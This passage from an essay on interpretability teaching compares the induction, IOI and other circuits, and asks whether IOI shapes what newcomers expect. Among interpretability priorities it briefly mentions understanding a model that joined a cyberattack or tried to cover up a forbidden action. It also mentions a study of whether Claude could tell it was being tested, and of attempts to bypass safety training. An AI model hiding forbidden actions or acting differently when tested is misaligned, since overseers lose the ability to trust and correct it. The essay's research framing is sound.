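Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each, then removed the first head's output from the second head's queries, keys or values. Removing it from the queries reduced accuracy by about 100%, from the values by 93% and from the keys by 27%. These figures suggest that the layers interact mainly through queries and values, although the abstract says queries and keys.

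Comparing the toy model with GPT-2 small doesn't establish Adhikari's suggestion that pretrained models may have needlessly complex circuits because they have to learn so many tasks at once. GPT-2 small has to recognise thousands of names anywhere in a sentence, whereas in the toy task the names are always in the same places. Each training batch also contained all 60 sequences, so perfect accuracy does not show that the model could handle a new one. Without position embeddings, the two-head model was right only about 70% of the time, which suggests it depends a good deal on the fixed layout.

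It would still make a good half-hour exercise before or after the GPT-2 version, though it can't introduce a new kind of behaviour. A student can train the model in a notebook, inspect every weight, and see that different circuits can perform the same task.

### The five circuits side by side

In the table, chain length is the number of components that pass information to one another in sequence. The performance figures come from different measures and tests, so they can't be used to rank the circuits.

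| | Induction | IOI | Greater-than | Docstring | Gendered pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Two layers, attention only | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 small | Four layers, attention only | GPT-2 small |
| Components | 2 heads | 26 heads | 7 heads, 4 MLP layers | 8 heads | 5 main heads, several MLP layers |
| Longest chain | 2 heads | 4 heads | 1 head, then up to 4 MLP layers | 3 heads | 3 heads, with MLP layers between them |
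| Performance explained | No single figure | 87% of logit difference | 89% of probability difference | 42% accuracy, against 56% for the model | 65% of the model's score |
| Code | Notebooks and course exercises | Notebooks and course exercises | Research code in Redwood's library | Colab notebook | Hackathon code |
| Compute | Free notebook | Free notebook | Free notebook for the main patching runs | Free notebook | Free notebook for patching, more for the automatic search |
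| What only it teaches | Reading an algorithm from the weights | Backup heads and heads that oppose the answer | How neurons combine to make a comparison | One head with two jobs | An association that isn't in the prompt |

The compute entries for the three alternatives are estimates based on model size. The estimate for the automatic pronoun search is the least certain. Conmy's team needed eight minutes on a powerful A100 GPU for a simple IOI run, and the pronoun search splits the model more finely.

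A course that already teaches IOI would gain the most for the time spent by adding the greater-than circuit right after it. Students would already have GPT-2 small loaded and a path patching function written, and they would recognise heads 5.5 and 6.9. They could reproduce the main result in an afternoon if someone prepared the prompts and rewrote the code. They would also work on MLP layers, which IOI exercises mostly skip, and have to choose a metric for a task with many correct answers. To make room, a teacher could shorten the part of the IOI exercise that reproduces the paper's later results.

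The docstring circuit would take less preparation but would mostly give students more practice with attention heads. The pronoun task would widen the subject matter further than greater-than, and it needs only a few new prompts. But its published circuit comes from a weekend's work with a questionable baseline, so it suits an open-ended project better than an exercise with an answer key. Students could start by repeating the search with "Sarah" in place of "That person" to see which components remain.

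## Whether the narrow choice shapes what new researchers expect

A student who learns little besides induction heads and IOI might conclude that most of a language model works the same way. The student would then expect an unfamiliar behaviour to depend on a few components, mostly attention heads, that follow a rule a person could write down. They would also expect that they could study the behaviour by looking at a single output token.

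The claim that these circuits shape what new researchers expect needs different evidence from the claim that the circuits are unusual. The IOI team warned that its task was probably unrepresentative, and called its approach "streetlight interpretability". But students can know that an example is unusual and not generalize from it. People who learn programming by printing "Hello, world" don't expect most programs to be one line long. The hypothesis is right only if students who start with a different circuit expect something different.

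### What the two circuits share

| Expectation | Induction | IOI | What both leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few components | 2 heads | 26 of 144 heads | Behaviours that depend on thousands of small contributions |
| Attention heads do the work | The original model has no MLP layers | The circuit treats MLP layers as background | Computation inside MLP layers |
| The model follows an algorithm | "A B ... A" gives B | Output the name that isn't repeated | Many partial rules that add up to an answer |
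| One token is enough | The next token | One name or the other | Long answers, conversations and written reasoning |

Induction and indirect object identification both mainly involve moving a word from one place to another, which is what attention heads do. Nanda pointed this out in his 2022 advice to newcomers, and gave "ice cream" as a contrasting case. To predict "sundae", a model needs both "ice" and "cream", since "ice rink" and "clotted cream" don't suggest it. Combining two conditions probably takes an MLP layer. A course that chooses copying tasks therefore mostly teaches attention heads, even if that wasn't the intention.

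The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit only loosely fits the expectation that circuits are small, since it contains 18% of the model's attention heads. It seems small partly because a diagram groups those heads into seven labelled boxes.

### Why a first example might stick

The philosopher Thomas Kuhn gave a general reason to take the hypothesis seriously. In the 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, he argued that students learn a science mainly by working through standard problems, which he called exemplars, rather than from its stated laws. They then come to see new problems as similar to ones they have solved. Every physics student knows that force equals mass times acceleration, but students need practice with falling bodies and pendulums to know what to put into the equation in an unfamiliar case.

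If Kuhn is right, the IOI exercise teaches students path patching and also the habit of approaching a new behaviour by looking for two candidate answers, writing a contrasting prompt and asking which heads carry the difference. This habit is very useful when the new behaviour resembles IOI. When it doesn't, a one-sentence warning that IOI is unrepresentative may not help much, because students have spent hours forming the habit.

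In 2011, Rachel Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli, who study the history and philosophy of biology, distinguished model organisms from the many other organisms that scientists experiment on. Biologists expect results from a model organism such as the fruit fly to apply to a wide range of species, and they build shared strains, databases and methods around it. The 2025 review of open problems compares language models to model organisms when it discusses which ones to study in depth.

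Researchers have shared tools for studying GPT-2 small, but findings about it generalize less well, because other models often do the IOI task with different heads. Good tools can make a subject of study popular well before anyone knows how widely the results apply, and people may then take its popularity as evidence that they apply widely.

Kuhn, Ankeny and Leonelli describe how such an effect could work. They didn't study people learning interpretability.

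### What is known about learners

No published survey or experiment seems to have tested whether learning these circuits changes what people expect the circuits behind other behaviours to look like. ARENA's confidence ratings don't measure this, since participants could become more confident whether their expectations became more or less realistic.

The closest thing to direct evidence comes from Nanda, who has supervised many beginners. In 2022 he said that one of the biggest mistakes beginners make in the field is inventing convoluted explanations for simple phenomena. In 2025 he wrote that he often saw newcomers working on older topics that he no longer thought productive.

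Both remarks fit the hypothesis, but neither supports it strongly. Someone who expects a neat algorithm may well build an elaborate story around a model that has only learned that two words go together. But beginners in other sciences also over-explain, without any exposure to IOI. Newcomers may also work on old topics simply because catching up with the literature takes time.

### What people studied next

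If the first examples shape expectations, later researchers will probably choose similar tasks. In a small sample of four well-known circuits from 2023 and 2024, all four teams used the IOI paper's methods or automated versions of them.

| Task | Short prompts from a template | One-token answer | Rule fits in a sentence | MLP layers in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
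| Docstring | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, the model has none |
| Gendered pronouns | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not in detail |
| Acronyms | Yes | No, three tokens | Yes | No |

All four tasks use short template prompts and have a simple rule, and three have one-token answers. None involves a conversation or an answer longer than three tokens. Two of the four explanations include MLP layers, and greater-than depends on them, so the sample does not support the idea that people look only at attention heads.

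A larger sample is the 38 problems about circuits in real models that Nanda offered newcomers in 2022. Fourteen of the descriptions mention attention heads, six mention MLP layers or neurons, and two of these six mention both. The MLP count is low partly because Nanda put superposition in a separate category.

Both counts show a preference for tasks like IOI, but not what caused it. People also chose these tasks because they were easier and because the software was built around short prompts and single tokens. Redwood had written down much the same criteria before any course taught the IOI circuit. A researcher who correctly expected most behaviours to be messy would still have good reason to study acronym prediction.

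### How one example misled researchers about neurons

Nanda also told newcomers in 2022 to expect tasks involving MLP layers to be harder, because researchers were "much more confused" about how to reverse-engineer them. One reason was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons, so each neuron helps represent several unrelated concepts. If so, beginners are better off studying attention heads.

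A famous example of superposition is now in doubt. In 2019 Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image classifier where a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. In "Zoom In", they interpreted this as the network storing the car there for later neurons to recover. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* called this a misreading, because no later neuron reads the combination. It was the only such circuit the pair showed, and the only one Cammarata ever saw.

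This is the closest documented case to what the hypothesis describes. Experienced researchers drew a general lesson from one worked example, and much of the field came to share it. But people who had never seen the car circuit had other reasons to give up on neurons. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic rated the neurons of a small model for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

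The newer figures are very different. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. The audit is preliminary, and the percentages depend on how broad a "job" can be.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, explain part of the change. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, though the texts that activate it seem to be about two unrelated subjects. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time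 or less. Facts depended on many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) reports that circuits made of MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of features from sparse autoencoders. About 100 neurons were enough to control subject-verb agreement. Redwood's early results had suggested that the choice between "is" and "was" involved a huge number of small effects. The models and methods differ, so these results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that whether a behaviour looks very spread out or fairly compact can depend on how researchers divide the model.

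"Compact" is relative, however. In Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, keeping only the most active 320 of 4,096 neurons in the selected parts of one model raised its loss by just 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in loss and tested 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has roughly 35 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose about twentyfold:

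$$35 \times \frac{21.5}{37.9} \approx 20$$

As models get larger, a student would be increasingly right to expect a small *share* of the model to matter, but increasingly wrong to expect a small *number* of components, as in the IOI diagram.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that researchers originally took up interpretability to explain unexpected and sometimes harmful behaviour. Neurons that are easy to describe on ordinary text might be harder to describe when a model behaves in these ways.

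Nanda's advice made sense with the tools of 2022. Four years later, difficulty is a much weaker reason to leave MLP layers out of a first course. The neuron results also complicate the hypothesis. IOI may have made people too optimistic about finding tidy algorithms, and the car circuit made them too pessimistic about reading neurons. Both effects would have pushed beginners towards attention heads.

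### Arithmetic without an algorithm

Arithmetic looks like a perfect task for a researcher trained on IOI because it has one right answer and schoolchildren learn an algorithm for it. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) studied how four models, including Llama3-8B, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =".

They started much as the IOI team had, by patching in activations from other prompts. A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the final position, and the MLP layers did most of the remaining computation. The circuit recovered 96% of the model's performance on their measure. A course might have stopped there, with a diagram showing the MLPs as a single box that computes the answer.

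Nikankin and colleagues examined how Llama3-8B does arithmetic. The right answer becomes readable at the final position only from layer 16 of 32. In each of the 16 later layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5%, were enough to get the answers right. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond when an operand is even or falls within a certain range.

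No such neuron can do the subtraction alone, but several together can. Suppose one neuron boosts results from 150 to 180, another even results, a third results ending in 8, and a fourth results from 140 to 160. Then 158 is the only result that all four boost. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because the rules work side by side in no particular order.

Researchers sorted 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator into types of heuristic. To check that the types mattered, they removed all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts where the heuristic applied, and by less on other prompts. The model could often still find the answer because other heuristics supported it.

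Prompts that the model got wrong had more applicable heuristic neurons than those it got right, but together these neurons supported the right answer slightly less. A shortage of heuristics therefore doesn't explain the mistakes. The heuristics also built up gradually in Pythia-6.9B, over more than 100,000 training steps, whereas induction heads form abruptly.

Three of the four expectations would have misled a student here. The circuit has thousands of important neurons, it relies mainly on MLP layers, and it doesn't follow the algorithm a person would use. The fourth held only because the researchers restricted the numbers so that every answer was one token long. They also used only prompts the model answered correctly to find the circuit, as circuit researchers often do.

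"Bag of heuristics" may overstate the disorder. Nikankin and colleagues defined the types of heuristic themselves after looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that people tend to impose their own categories on models. The usual written method for subtraction also needs separate digits, but these models receive "226" as one token. A model given one digit at a time might do something closer to what children learn.

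### When researchers try whatever prompt interests them

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs built from some 30 million learned features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic was selling at the time. They covered a much wider range of subjects than earlier circuit papers, including poems, medical questions, refusals and attempts to get around the model's safety training.

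*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. Its published examples are successes, which it calls a biased sample. The figure can't tell us how many behaviours have a simple mechanism, because the prompts weren't chosen at random and some of the failures come from the method. But circuit researchers rarely report how often they fail, and the published work on indirect object identification and induction heads gives newcomers no such figure.

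Even the successes were less tidy than IOI. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model works out "Texas" and then "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for Texas with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". But the graph also has a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" that skips "Texas". The model also combines two paths when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. It reaches "basketball" partly through information about Jordan and partly through a general tendency to name some sport. The researchers found parallel paths like these for almost every prompt.

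Studying a single token can miss how a model plans a line of poetry. After a line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break between them. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Someone who patched only the last word would have missed that the plan also shaped the words before it. The researchers found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

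Attribution graphs take the model's attention patterns as given and don't explain why a head attends where it does, which is what the induction circuit explains best. This limitation is almost the reverse of IOI's. A student who started with attribution graphs might come to expect meaningful features everywhere and not ask how information gets from one word to the next.

The arithmetic and Claude studies are good evidence that the four expectations are often wrong, but they aren't evidence about whether anyone who took a course on IOI still holds them.

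### Why the expectations may not last

A student who finishes the IOI exercise has already seen several of these expectations turn out to be wrong. The name mover heads have backups, some heads make the right answer less likely, and the published circuit doesn't explain the MLP layers. The rule also doesn't describe indirect objects correctly, as one reader told the IOI team soon after it announced the result.

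Whether students see the awkward results depends on how far they get, since these mostly come later in the exercise or in follow-up papers. Someone who stops after matching their heatmap to the diagram of 26 heads has seen a success. Some ARENA participants in summer 2026 said they had finished only about half of the week's material.

The field as a whole has moved on from IOI, first to sparse autoencoders and then to attribution graphs. Several of the people who did most to spread the two circuits took part in that move. McDougall, who wrote ARENA's IOI exercises, is a co-author of the Claude study. In December 2025, he, Nanda and Conmy were among the Google DeepMind researchers who explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* their team's turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

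Nanda began a talk about the change with Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested. Unlike indirect object identification, that question has no template sentence with two names. By then he had written that fully reverse-engineering a model seemed "basically doomed". He thought models had some high-level structure that people can understand and a very long tail of niche heuristics.

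Anthropic's team, which published the first work on induction heads, has made a similar move. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus on fully understanding a network's mechanisms and now gives more weight to work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One example is finding out what a model was "thinking" when it took part in a cyberattack or tried to cover up a forbidden action.

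The researchers who knew the two circuits best changed their minds when the evidence changed, which suggests that early examples don't fix people's expectations for good. But they had years of research to learn from, and they took about three years after the IOI paper to make the change official. A newcomer in the third week of a course has had neither that experience nor that much time. ARENA's new chapters on other methods and on alignment science should help if students reach them.

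### What critics and defenders say

Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, argued in a 2023 series of essays that mechanistic interpretability relied too much on toy problems. He argued that if a task is simple enough for a person to guess the mechanism, success on it is weak evidence of success on tasks where nobody can guess. Redwood had specifically asked for such simple tasks. Casper wanted researchers to show that their tools were useful to engineers, for instance by finding flaws deliberately planted in a model.

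This objection is stronger against IOI as research than against IOI as an exercise, since an exercise needs a known answer. But if students only test hypotheses they could have guessed, they get no practice at noticing when the true explanation isn't among them.

Lawrence Chan, who had helped the IOI team respond to its peer reviewers, later gave the work a more mixed review. Chan liked much of it, including the lesson that causal experiments are powerful but hard to do properly. Chan also agreed with some of the reviewers' complaints. One reviewer had objected that the team had defined the task incorrectly, and the conference's chairs had asked for a stronger discussion of limitations and fewer overstated claims.

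Chan's most useful point for teaching is that researchers can reasonably treat a model's errors as noise when explaining why it does well, but must explain those errors too if they want to understand how it fails. Zhang and colleagues found that the IOI circuit reproduces only 15% of GPT-2 small's errors, which suggests that Chan's concern is justified. Students who have only explained correct answers may not think to investigate wrong ones.

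The main defence of the choice is Nanda's advice to start with tractable problems before harder ones. In 2022 he accepted that it was reasonable to call the IOI task cherry-picked, but argued that a well-understood case lets researchers see what a new technique misses. People learn most technical subjects by starting with easy cases, and it would be odd to start them on a task where even experts get a clear picture only a quarter of the time.

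The defence depends on the second step, and on students noticing when a method has misled them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that they will. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found "activity" related to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Meloux and colleagues warn that interpretability methods, including causal ones, can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything.

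A student who expects a small circuit may think they have found one even when there isn't one. The repeated-token test for induction heads is fairly safe, since a random head scores close to zero on it. Searching many heads for the ones that matter most is riskier, because some head always ranks first. Courses could easily guard against this by having students run the same search on a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights and compare the results.

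### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could test the hypothesis by recruiting people who have programmed a small transformer but never analysed a circuit, and assigning them at random to three groups. One group would work through IOI, another would spend the same number of hours on the arithmetic circuit, and the third would learn the same software with no worked circuit, to show what beginners expect anyway. Without the third group, a difference between the other two could mean either that IOI makes people too optimistic or that arithmetic makes them too pessimistic.

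Everyone would then see a set of unfamiliar behaviours and, before running anything, predict:

- how many components it would take to keep 90% of the model's performance;
- what share of the effect would come from MLP layers;
- how often a one-sentence rule would predict the model's mistakes;
- whether explaining the first token of an answer would explain the rest.

For the first question, a suitable score is

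$$b = \log_{10}\frac{\text{predicted number}}{\text{measured number}}$$

Someone who predicts 20 components for a behaviour that needs 2,000 scores −2. If the hypothesis is right, the IOI group will average lower than the group with no worked circuit. Some of the behaviours would have to be simple, or people could do well by always predicting many components. The organisers would also have to keep their analyses unpublished until the end, so that neither the students nor their AI assistants could look up the answers.

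The study need not be huge. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$\frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.5^2} \approx 63$$

people, or 189 in all. That is more than seven ARENA rounds the size of the one in summer 2026, but the same round attracted 571 applications, so an online version could probably find enough volunteers.

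The participants should make a second set of predictions after their first independent project, and the organisers should record which behaviour each person chose to study. If the groups differ at first but not after the project, starting with IOI only makes beginners guess badly for a few weeks. If the difference lasts, and the IOI group keeps choosing short prompts with one-word answers, the choice of first circuit affects which parts of a model people go on to study.
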